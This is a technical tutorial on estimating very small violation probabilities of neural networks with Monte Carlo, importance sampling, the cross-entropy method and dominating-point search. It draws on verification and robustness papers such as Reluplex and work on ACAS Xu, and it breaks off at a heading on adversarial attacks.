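# Estimating Very Small Violation Probabilities in Neural Networks

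## Violation probability and the cost of plain Monte Carlo

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks label images, write text and, in prototypes, advise aircraft. Users often need a network to obey a definite rule on every input of some kind. For example, the label of a photograph should stay the same when a little noise is added, and a network that advises aircraft should not tell one to hold course when another is coming head-on. Trained networks tend to obey such rules on nearly all inputs, but not all. If a network breaks its rule on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see no violations, and cannot distinguish the network from one that never fails. Estimating how often it fails is a problem of rare-event statistics. The two dominant families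 of methods are importance sampling and adaptive multilevel splitting. Both are used because simple counting requires far too many samples when violations are rare.

### What the probability measures

The network takes an input x, which is a list of numbers. The input region is the set of inputs on which the rule, or property, has to hold. The input distribution π0 is a probability distribution over that region and settles how much each part of it counts. A score function s turns the property into a number: s(x) is zero or more exactly when x breaks the property, and below zero a higher value should mean that a violation is nearer. The violation probability is then

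p = P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from π0.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed this probability as a measure of network robustness. When π0 is uniform, it equals the fraction of the region's volume occupied by violating inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) calls that fraction the adversarial density when the region surrounds a single input.

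As an example with few inputs, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks that formed a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has five outputs, one for each possible advisory ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the advisory with the lowest output is followed. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The input region is a box in which the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the intruder's heading is almost opposite, and both aircraft are fast. A suitable score is the lowest of the other four outputs minus the output for "clear of conflict",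 which is at least zero exactly when "clear of conflict" has the lowest output or ties for it. With a uniform π0 on the box, p is the share of these head-on encounters in which the network advises "clear of conflict".

An image classifier is an example with many inputs. The region contains every picture that differs by at most ε in each pixel from one picture that the network labels correctly. π0 is often uniform here too, which is equivalent to adding independent uniform noise to each pixel. The network produces one raw output, or logit, per class. The usual score is the logit margin, which is the largest logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative as long as the network chooses the correct class.

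The value of p depends on both the network and the distribution π0, which need not be uniform. If an analyst fitted π0 to records of real encounters, the same aircraft network would have a different p.

### A proof or a probability

Complete verification determines only whether a violating input exists. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues handles networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network is linear, and a standard linear programming method can solve the problem. With 300 units there may be 2^300 combinations, so Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits into cases only when necessary. It returns either a violating input or a proof that none exists. For the head-on property, it proved that no violating input exists for any of the 42 networks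 to which the property applied, in a little under eight hours of total computing time.

The solver did less well on other properties. It ran out of time trying to prove that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a property that covers a large box of inputs. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every large network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. But large networks have been hard to verify. When Baluta and colleagues tried ERAN, a leading verifier of the time, on five large image classifiers, it timed out on all of them.

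Even a finished verification run may not show how much of the input box violates the property. For one aircraft property, Reluplex found a violating input, which shows that the network can fail but not whether failures fill a third of the box or a billionth of it. A violation also does not necessarily disqualify a network. Reluplex found violations of another property in 35 networks, and a later review judged the behaviour acceptable.

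Sampling has the opposite weakness, because no number of trials without a violation proves that violations are absent. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues object that faulty behaviour could still exist in the continuum of inputs between them. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) compares a splitting-based test with a complete verifier on 225 collision-avoidance cases. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier certified. It also passed nine that the verifier did not certify, even though its threshold for acceptance was a violation probability of 10^-50. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine passes to a threshold that was still too high, but the test would also have passed these cases if it had failed to reach the violations.

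A violation probability of p = 0 also does not prove that no violation exists. A continuous distribution over a box gives probability zero to any set of measure zero, such as a single point, or a line or surface inside the box, and Webb and colleagues note that violating inputs could lie on such a set. ReLU networks limit how this can happen, because their outputs vary continuously with the input. If a continuous score such as the logit margin is strictly positive at some point of the box, it is positive in a whole neighbourhood of that point, and a uniform π0 gives that neighbourhood positive probability. But p can still be zero if violations occur only where the score touches zero without becoming positive, or in places that π0 leaves out. For instance, one aircraft property fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly 0. Headings sampled from a continuous range would never land on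 that slice, so the analyst has to define π0 on the slice itself.

A violation probability p can be positive but too small to matter in practice. For example, if an image has 784 pixels and the violating inputs form a box half as wide as the region in every pixel, they fill 2^-784 of the region's volume, or about 10^-236.

### Who needs such small numbers

A network that runs a billion times a day will produce a violation of probability 10^-9 about once a day. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network is unlikely to be perfect, so its maker has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy it. Baluta and colleagues cite proposals to include failure rates for perception systems in road-safety standards.

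Inputs that were very rare in training can also become much more common afterwards, especially when someone chooses them on purpose. This concern motivates *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). If no input becomes more than R times as likely as it was under π0, the violation probability rises to at most R times p. For a network with p = 10^-9, a shift with R = 1000 therefore raises the violation probability to at most one in a million.

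The bound doesn't help against an adversary who can choose the exact input, because no finite R covers that case. Against such an adversary, the distance to the nearest violation matters more than the frequency of violations, and Webb and colleagues concede that their approach may be unsuitable. The two measures can rank networks differently. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, one of which has a more distant nearest violation but far more violations in total. That classifier does worse under randomized smoothing, a defence that takes the most common label over many noisy copies of an input.

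### The price of counting

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate p. Draw n independent inputs from π0, run the network on each, count the violations, or hits, and divide by n. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1−p). The estimate therefore has mean p, so it is unbiased, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n). For a tiny p that standard deviation is tiny too and looks reassuring for no good reason. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true probability:

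relative error = √((1−p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1−p is close to 1, and the relative error is approximately 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. The formula does not include the number of input dimensions or the network's design. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, so n = 100/p. For p = 10^-9, that is 10^11 runs of the network.

Whether 10^11 samples are feasible depends on the network. On a very small network with six inputs, Webb and colleagues drew 10^10 samples in about three minutes, so 10^11 would have taken half an hour. On an image classifier with some two million parameters, they drew 5 million samples in about an hour, a rate at which 10^11 would take more than two years. Hardware ten times faster would cut both times to a tenth, but a violation ten times rarer would cancel that gain because estimating it takes ten times as many samples.

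The formula can also be used to check published reference values. To test faster methods on small language models, Wu and Hilton computed "ground truth" from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, for output probabilities down to 10^-9. At a probability of 10^-9, the expected number of hits is about four, so the reference value has a relative error near 50%.

### What zero hits justify

If the expected number of violations, np, is far below 1, the most likely count is zero, and the estimate is zero whether p is 10^-10 or 10^-20, as Wu and Hilton remark. Webb and colleagues encountered this problem with 500 properties of a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Plain Monte Carlo found no violations for 8 of those 172, even with 10^10 samples per property.

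A run with no violations still puts an upper limit on p. The probability that n independent draws contain no violations is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were any higher, a run with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time, so this value is the exact 95% upper bound on p. For large n it is very nearly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a confidence of 1−α, the 3 becomes ln(1/α), which is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The same calculation applies when a small medical trial records no adverse events, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula for that case that works at any chosen confidence level.

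For the eight missed properties, the data supported the claim that p is below 3 × 10^-10. They did not show that no violation exists. The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a valid bound over many repetitions. Saying that p lies below the bound with 95% probability would also require a prior distribution for p.

If a run produces k hits, the exact upper bound is likewise the value of p at which k or fewer hits would have a probability of 5%, which is about 4.7/n for one hit and 6.3/n for two. A single hit proves that the property can fail but leaves the failure probability very uncertain, since the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, a factor of 220. These bounds hold for any network and sample size, provided that the draws are independent and come from π0.

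### Accepting a network at a critical probability

Often the user only needs to know whether p lies below some critical probability p_c. Under the zero-hit rule, the user can draw 3/p_c inputs and accept the network if none of them violates the property. At p_c = 10^-9 this takes 3 billion runs, about a thirtieth of what a 10% estimate would take at the same probability, and the number still grows in proportion to 1/p_c. The test also often rejects networks that meet the threshold. A network whose p is a third of p_c produces one hit on average and passes only 37% of the time.

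Baluta and colleagues built a more economical test, PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If p is at most θ, the test answers "Yes" with probability at least 1−δ; if p exceeds θ + η, it answers "No" with probability at least 1−δ. Between the two it promises nothing. Its building block compares two trial values θ1 < θ2 on one batch of

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ)

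samples. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, standard inequalities for how far a sample fraction strays from its mean. A wide gap between θ1 and θ2 makes the batch small, so PROVERO tries wide gaps on either side of the threshold first and halves them only while the question stays open. It divides δ among these attempts to keep the total error in check. If p is far above the threshold, the saving is large. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, the test needs 4,246 samples, against more than 55 million for direct estimation to the same tolerance.

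The test needs many samples when the threshold p_c is small. With θ1 = 0 and θ2 = p_c, the formula gives a batch of 2 ln(1/δ)/p_c samples. The block then returns "Yes" only if the batch contains no hits, which is the zero-hit rule with twice as many samples. With θ1 = p_c and θ2 = 2p_c, the batch size is about 14 ln(1/δ)/p_c. The published experiments used thresholds between 10^-4 and 10^-2. The runs at 10^-4 had a tolerance of 10^-3, so a "Yes" excludes only values of p above 0.0011, and they took about 80,000 samples per image on average. Tit and colleagues say the test cannot be used for low values because the number of samples grows with 1/p_c.

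A network with p = 0 and one with p = p_c give identical results until the first hit, and at p = p_c the chance of no hit in n draws is about e^(−n·p_c). Any test that uses only hits and misses on inputs from π0 therefore needs around ln(1/δ)/p_c draws to reliably pass the first network and stop the second, whatever its batch schedule. To need fewer draws, a method has to change one of these conditions. Importance sampling draws from a distribution that favours violations and corrects for the change. Splitting uses the value of s as well as its sign, and works up through intermediate levels.

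### Markov chains and the Metropolis–Hastings rule

Splitting and some forms of importance sampling need draws from a distribution that cannot be sampled directly. A typical example is π0 restricted to inputs with s(x) ≥ L, where few inputs reach L. Drawing from π0 and discarding everything below L would waste most of the draws, as plain Monte Carlo does. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead takes a random walk that forms a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. The steps are chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each part of the space in proportion to its probability under the desired distribution, called the target.

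The Metropolis–Hastings rule does this with proposals that the walk may refuse. Write γ(x) for the target density up to an unknown constant factor. In the example, γ(x) equals π0(x) where s(x) ≥ L and zero elsewhere. From the current state x, draw a candidate x' from a proposal distribution g(x'|x), such as a small random shift. Move to x' with probability

A = min{1, γ(x') g(x|x') / (γ(x) g(x'|x))},

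and otherwise stay at x and count it once more.

The rule works because it makes probability flow equally in both directions between any two states. When x follows the target distribution, steps from x to x' occur in proportion to γ(x) g(x'|x) A, which equals the smaller of γ(x) g(x'|x) and γ(x') g(x|x'). Swapping x and x' leaves this value unchanged, so the state still follows the target distribution after the step. The unknown constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so it cancels.

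When π0 is uniform and the proposal is symmetric, the formula reduces to accepting x' if it lies in the region and s(x') ≥ L, and staying put otherwise. For example, suppose π0 is uniform between 0 and 1 and the condition is x ≥ 0.5. From 0.70, the chain accepts a proposal of 0.62 and moves there. If the next proposal is 0.41, the chain rejects it and records 0.62 again. For a real network, computing the score of each candidate inside the region takes one run of the network.

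Successive states of the chain resemble each other, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent draws, and the binomial bounds, which assume independence, no longer apply. The chain also takes time to lose its dependence on its starting point. If the target consists of separate pieces, small steps may never cross from one to another. Because the normalizing constant cancels, the chain does not estimate it. When the target is π0 restricted to violating inputs, that constant is p itself, so a chain can produce any number of violations without providing an estimate of how rare they are.

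## How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws inputs from a biasing distribution, q, instead of π0. Each violating input drawn from q counts as a fraction of a hit, and the fraction is smaller the more likely the input is under q relative to π0.

### The weighted estimator

Draw n independent inputs from q, run the network on each, and compute

p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{s(x_i) ≥ 0} w(x_i), with w(x) = π0(x)/q(x).

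The indicator 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is the weight. If q produces a violating input a thousand times as often as π0 does, that input's weight is 1/1000. If q equals π0, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

To find the mean of the estimate, write V for the set of violating inputs. Each term of the sum has mean

∫_V (π0(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫_V π0(x) dx = p.

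The density q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased as long as q is positive at every violating input that π0 can produce. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, includes this condition in the definition of the method. If q is zero on some of these inputs, the integral omits them, and the mean is less than p by exactly their probability under π0. The estimate stays unbiased if q is zero on inputs that obey the property.

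The variance of the estimate is (M − p²)/n, where

M = ∫_V π0(x)²/q(x) dx

is the second moment of a single term. Dividing by p² gives a squared relative error of M/p² − 1 per sample, and a 10% error takes 100 times that many samples. For plain Monte Carlo M equals p, which gives back the earlier figure of about 100/p. Because q is in the denominator, M becomes very large if q rarely draws violating inputs that are fairly likely under π0. It can even be infinite.

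### The zero-variance distribution

A variance cannot be negative, so M is never below p². When violations exist, one distribution reaches this limit: π0 restricted to violations, with density π0(x)/p on V and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it is a violation with weight exactly p. A single sample would therefore give the exact answer, as *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) points out. But the density contains p, so computing the weight requires already knowing the answer. A Markov chain can draw from this distribution without knowing p, but it does not supply the weight.

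Statisticians often avoid unknown constants with self-normalized importance sampling, which divides the total weight of the violations by the total weight of all draws. This does not help here, because if every draw is a violation, the ratio is 1 whatever p is. The self-normalized estimate also requires q to cover the inputs that obey the property, and Owen notes that its best q puts only half of its probability on violations. Even with that q, the squared relative error per sample is about 4 for small p, so a 10% error takes at least 400 samples.

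The zero-variance distribution is still a useful guide for choosing q. A good q should put its probability on violations and favour those most likely under π0.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose the input is a single number with a standard Gaussian distribution, and a violation is any x ≥ 6. Then p = Φ(−6) ≈ 9.9 × 10^-10, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For q, keep the same shape and move the mean from 0 to 6, the most probable violating input. Half of the draws are now violations. The ratio of the two densities is

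w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−6)²/2) = e^(18 − 6x).

A draw of 5.4 contributes nothing. A draw of 6.1 contributes 8.4 × 10^-9, and a draw of 7 contributes 3.8 × 10^-11. For the second moment, the exponents combine into a complete square:

M = ∫ from 6 to ∞ of (1/√(2π)) e^(36 − (x+6)²/2) dx = e^36 · Φ(−12) ≈ 7.7 × 10^-18.

Dividing the second moment by p² and subtracting 1 gives a squared relative error of about 6.9 per sample. About 690 samples are therefore enough for a 10% relative error, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 10^11.

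The number of samples needed depends on the size of the shift. For a mean of μ, the second moment is e^(μ²) · Φ(−(6+μ)). Reaching a 10% error takes about 94,000 samples with μ = 3 and about 1.8 million with μ = 10. Nearly every draw is a violation with μ = 10, so a high hit rate is no evidence that q is a good choice. The larger shift does worse because 96% of p comes from inputs between 6 and 6.5, and a run of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian centred at 10 has only an 18% chance of including one in that range. Most runs of this size therefore give an estimate that is far too low, and the few that do include such an input can give one that is far too high.

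### Efficiency as violations become rarer

*Variance Reduction Methods II* (Haugh, 2004) uses the same example with a threshold of 20, where p is about 2.8 × 10^-89. Moving the mean to 20 gives a squared relative error of about 24 per sample, so a 10% relative error takes about 2,400 samples, compared with 690 at a threshold of 6. For a large threshold γ, the squared relative error per sample is about 1.25γ, while p shrinks roughly like e^(−γ²/2).

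Two standard criteria describe this kind of growth. Let p_γ be a probability that tends to zero as γ grows, and let Z_γ be one term of an unbiased estimator for it. The estimator has *bounded relative error* if

limsup E[Z_γ²] / p_γ² < ∞ as γ → ∞.

In words, some fixed number of samples achieves a given relative error however rare the violation becomes. The estimator has *logarithmic efficiency*, also known as asymptotic optimality, if

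lim log E[Z_γ²] / log p_γ = 2 as γ → ∞.

The limit cannot exceed 2, because E[Z_γ²] is at least p_γ² and both logarithms are negative. Plain Monte Carlo has E[Z_γ²] = p_γ, so its limit is 1. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) gives the definition in another form, requiring Var(Z_γ)/p_γ^(2−ε) to tend to zero for every ε > 0. The number of samples needed can then grow as violations become rarer, but more slowly than any positive power of 1/p_γ. In the Gaussian example, the ratio of logarithms is 1.90 at a threshold of 6 and 1.98 at 20. The shifted Gaussian is logarithmically efficient, but its relative error is unbounded because 1.25γ keeps growing.

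*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses logarithmic efficiency as its criterion for networks. Both criteria concern a sequence of ever rarer events, but a tester has one network with one p. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that the criteria also don't measure how accurate the estimated variance is. In the example above with the mean at 10, a run that misses the likeliest violations underestimates both M and p, so its reported error is too small.

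The criteria can also be too strict. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that q can often leave out the less important violating regions without much practical loss, even when the variance makes q look inefficient. It proposes a weaker criterion that such a q can meet. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies how many samples q needs when it is not optimal, as is usual in practice.

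### Weights in many dimensions

Now suppose the input has 784 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, as many as a small image has pixels, and a violation still means that the first coordinate is at least 6. The analyst moves the mean of that coordinate to 6, which is right, but gives the other 783 a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. Those coordinates have no effect on the violation, but they do affect the weight, because the densities of independent coordinates multiply. Rebeschini (2018), in *Advanced Simulation*, gives the variance of the weight that d such coordinates produce when their standard deviation is σ:

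(σ⁴/(2σ² − 1))^(d/2) − 1.

For σ = 1.2 and d = 100 this is about 133. (The lecture gives 1.8 × 10^4, which is the value for d = 200.) The second moment M grows by the same power, so 100 mismatched coordinates multiply it by 134. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 106,000 samples instead of 690. With all 783 coordinates mismatched, it takes about 4 × 10^19 samples, far more than plain Monte Carlo needs.

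This shows up in testing as weight degeneracy, where a few draws carry almost all of the total weight. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. As an example, Owen estimates the probability that a software project takes more than 70 days, when it has ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average. Multiplying the mean length of every task by four gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw held 43% of the weight.

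Webb and colleagues preferred splitting for this reason. The usual way to fit q automatically is the cross-entropy method, which they considered inappropriate for networks with many inputs because importance sampling is "well known to scale poorly". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) likewise reports that splitting scales better to higher dimensions.

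But the calculation shows that the extra samples are needed because of the mismatch, which can be avoided even in many dimensions. If the other 783 coordinates keep their original distribution, their densities cancel from the weight, and 690 samples are enough again. The shift can also involve every coordinate. Suppose a violation occurs when the sum of all 784 coordinates, divided by 28, is at least 6. Shifting every mean by 6/28, or about 0.21, gives exactly the same error as before, because this is the original problem in rotated coordinates.

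Owen fixed the project example in a similar way. He lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10^-5 with a standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo.

A low-dimensional shift therefore avoids the problem if the analyst knows the direction fairly precisely. In the Gaussian example, a shift of length 6 that is 20 degrees off raises the number of samples needed from 690 to about 58,000. Webb and colleagues' objection is strongest when the analyst knows no such direction and has to fit q in every coordinate from noisy samples.

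Drawing a tenth of the samples from π0 itself limits the harm a bad q can do. If the weights use the density of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo. This does not make a poor q useful, since estimating p = 10^-9 with a 10% error could still take up to 10^12 samples.

### Fitting q with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from a family of distributions q(x; v), such as Gaussians with adjustable means and variances, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio of two densities. Minimizing that divergence is equivalent to choosing v to maximize

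E[1{s(X) ≥ 0} ln q(X; v)], with X drawn from π0.

The unknown p only multiplies this objective by a constant, so we can find the best v without knowing p. For many standard families, the solution is a simple formula. For a Gaussian, it is the weighted mean and covariance of the violating draws. De Boer and colleagues point out that directly minimizing the variance of the estimate, the more obvious goal, generally requires complicated numerical optimization.

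The formula is useless while no draw violates the property, so the method approaches the threshold in stages:

1. Start with v chosen so that q equals π0.
2. Draw N inputs from the current q and compute their scores. Set the level L to the score that a fraction ρ of the draws reach, or to zero if that score is above zero.
3. Refit v to the draws with s(x) ≥ L, giving each the weight π0(x)/q(x) for the q that produced it.
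4. If L is below zero, return to step 2 with the new q.
5. Otherwise draw a fresh sample from the final q and compute the weighted estimate p̂.

The fraction ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, with ρ = 0.1, an adjustable mean and very large samples, the levels correspond to thresholds of 1.28, 3.04, 4.60 and finally 6. The final mean is 6.16, which does almost exactly as well as the mean of 6 chosen by hand.

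De Boer and colleagues tested the method on a graph with five edges of random length, where the rare event is that the shortest path between two points is at least 2 long. Over five rounds of 1,000 draws each, the method substantially raised the mean lengths of four edges and left the fifth nearly unchanged. A final sample of 100,000 draws estimated the probability at 1.34 × 10^-5, with an estimated relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 10^8 samples for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long.

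The result depends on whether the family can resemble the zero-variance distribution. Owen fitted the mean of a single Gaussian to a two-dimensional problem where a violation means that either coordinate exceeds 6. The mean moved towards one of the two violating regions, and the estimate was about half the true value. The estimator was still unbiased because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, but almost no run would draw a sample from the other region.

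Fitting q is hard in high dimension. A Gaussian with 784 coordinates has 307,720 variances and covariances, and estimating them reliably takes more than that many draws in each round. Degenerate weights also cause problems, because if one draw holds nearly all the weight, the weighted covariance is close to zero and the next q shrinks to a point. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes this collapse and counters it by projecting onto a single direction. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) puts the practical limit at around 100 dimensions, even for families of distributions designed for high dimension, and builds q from the few directions that matter most for the failure. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare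 events in high dimensions* (2022) first finds the most important failure point by optimization, then uses derivatives there to choose a small subspace for the cross-entropy fit. All three methods depend on the violations having low-dimensional structure, and only the single-direction projection works without derivatives of the score.

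## Choosing the biasing distribution for a neural network

The cross-entropy method finds violations by sampling. If the network's weights are available, an analyst can instead search for violations by optimization and centre q on them. An exact search has an efficiency guarantee but works only for small networks. Adversarial attacks can search larger networks, but without that guarantee. If the system under test is a slow simulator or returns only pass or fail, the analyst can train a faster model to approximate it and use that model to choose q.

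### Dominating points

Suppose π0 is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, for example because the analyst adds Gaussian noise to a photograph. The most probable violation is then the violating input that minimizes

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, this is the violating input nearest to μ.

Let a be this input. Moving the mean of q to a works well under a geometric condition. To keep the formulas short, choose coordinates in which μ is 0 and Σ is the identity. The weight is then

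w(x) = exp(|a|²/2 − a·x).

The weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2) on and beyond the plane through a perpendicular to the line from 0 to a, because a·x is at least |a|² there. If all violations lie in this region, the second moment M is at most exp(−|a|²/2) times p. As violations become rarer, p shrinks at nearly the same exponential rate as exp(−|a|²/2), so M behaves like p² on a logarithmic scale, as logarithmic efficiency requires. In the one-dimensional example with a threshold of 6, this bound on M is about 15 times p², and the actual value is about 8 times p².

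Violations on the near side of the plane break the argument, because their weights can be enormous. Bai and colleagues therefore use several centres, each with its own half-space. The inputs a_1, …, a_r are the dominating points of the violating set if

- every violation lies in at least one of the half-spaces (a_i − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a_i) ≥ 0;
- each a_i is the most probable violation in its own half-space;
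- the list no longer meets these conditions if any point is removed.

A convex violating set has just one dominating point. Two separate regions on opposite sides of the mean need at least two.

The biasing distribution is a mixture with equal shares,

q(x) = (1/r) Σ N(x; a_i, Σ),

where N(x; a_i, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean a_i. Since each centre receives only a fraction 1/r of the draws, the upper limit on the weights rises by a factor of r. If one region accounts for nearly all of p, the mixture can need up to r times as many samples as a single Gaussian centred there. If all r regions contribute equally and barely overlap, p is also r times larger, and the penalty disappears.

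### Searching a ReLU network exactly

To find the dominating points, Bai and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Consider a ReLU unit with input t and output y, and suppose that t always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. The unit is equivalent to the constraints

y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ t − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz, with z equal to 0 or 1.

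Setting z = 1 forces y = t, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. Convolution, normalization and average pooling are already linear, and max pooling needs a few more binary variables. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly with the number of units. The search then runs as follows:

1. Find the most probable violating input, a_1, by minimizing (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) subject to s(x) ≥ 0 and the network's constraints.
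2. Add the constraint (a_1 − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a_1) < 0, which cuts away the half-space that a_1 covers.
3. Find the most probable violation that remains, cut away its half-space too, and repeat.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no violation remains.
5. Draw inputs from the mixture centred on all the points found, run the network on them, and compute the weighted estimate.

Bai and colleagues prove that M/p² grows at most polynomially as the score threshold rises, which makes the estimator logarithmically efficient. The proof assumes that π0 is Gaussian and that the score is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, as in a ReLU network. It also assumes that the score exceeds any threshold with positive probability, which rules out scores that are bounded above. The guarantee also holds for a mixture of Gaussians if the analyst repeats the search for each component.

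This framework does not work for uniform noise, because all violations in the region have the same density and none is the most probable. An analyst can write each uniform coordinate as a nonlinear function of a Gaussian one, but the network is then no longer piecewise linear in the Gaussian coordinates, so neither the encoding nor the proof applies.

Bai and colleagues first ran experiments on two-input networks that they had trained to imitate simple formulas. In one experiment, the violating set was roughly convex and had a single dominating point. The baseline drew inputs uniformly from a box that contained the violations. As the input variance shrank and violations became rarer, the relative error rose from 5 to 55 for the baseline, but only from 2.5 to 10 with q centred on the dominating point. The required number of samples grows with the square of the relative error, so the baseline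 needed 4 times as many samples at the largest variance and about 30 times as many at the smallest. Finding the dominating point took less than half a second, even for a network with 200 units.

In a more realistic test, a network with 10 inputs and two small hidden layers classified telescope images as signal or background. A violation occurred when adding Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input changed its label. The search found 217 dominating points. With 50,000 samples per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level tested. The search had covered the whole violating set, which matters because intervals can be misleadingly narrow when q misses a region.

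The exact search is hard to scale for two reasons. First, it involves mixed-integer quadratic problems, which are NP-hard, and its last step is a complete verification problem because the solver has to prove that part of the input space contains no violations. The search therefore can't handle a network that is too large for a verifier. Second, the number of dominating points can be very large. If an input with 784 coordinates counts as a violation whenever any coordinate is above 6 or below −6, there are 1,568 dominating points. A trained network can have a far more complicated boundary, and a small digit classifier with 784 inputs has too many dominating points to list.

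### Leaving out some dominating points

In their later work on over-conservative efficiency criteria, Bai and colleagues base the case for an incomplete list on a weakness of the usual criteria, which infer accuracy from the variance through Chebyshev's inequality,

P(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ Var(Z)/(nδ²p²),

where Z is one term of the estimate and δ is the relative error that the user will tolerate. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance of a large error. When the variance is enormous the limit is useless, but a large error may still be very unlikely.

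A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Let π0 be a standard Gaussian and let a violation be any x ≥ 6 or x ≤ −7, so the dominating points are 6 and −7. The region below −7 contributes about 0.13% of p. If q is a Gaussian centred on 6 alone, a draw lands below −7 with probability 6 × 10^-39, and its weight is then at least 10^26. These rare draws dominate the variance. By the variance criterion, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 7 × 10^34 samples. In practice, a run of 690 draws will almost certainly include none below −7, and its estimate will be about as accurate as before, apart from a 0.13% shortfall.

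The same thing happened in one of the two-input experiments, where the violating set had two separate parts. The search found dominating points at (0.113, 4.162) and (4.187, 3.587). At an input variance of 0.3 per coordinate, the density at the second point is about three billion times lower than at the first, but half of the mixture's draws still went there.

Bai and colleagues propose a weaker criterion, *probabilistic efficiency*, which directly limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than a fraction δ. They prove that q can meet this criterion with only the most significant dominating points, provided that the number of samples does not grow exponentially as violations become rarer. With an exponentially large sample, some draws could land in an omitted region, and their huge weights would ruin the estimate.

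The proof concerns a violating set of fixed shape that moves away from the mean as violations become rarer. If one region starts 5% farther out than another, it stays 5% farther out, and its share of p tends to zero. A tester has a single network with fixed distances, so a region only slightly farther out can still hold much of p. In the example above, if the second region began at −6.1 instead of −7, omitting it would lose 35% of p. A thousand regions, each as unlikely as x ≤ −7, would also together contribute more than the region beyond 6. In the example with 1,568 equally probable points, all of them count as most significant, so none can be dropped under the theorem.

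A subset is therefore safe only if the omitted regions contribute little in total, and the proof does not establish this for any particular network. Bai and colleagues present the criterion as a complement to the older, variance-based ones, which they consider safer whenever an analyst can find all the dominating points. They also caution that using a subset may lead to underestimation.

### Using adversarial attacks as the search

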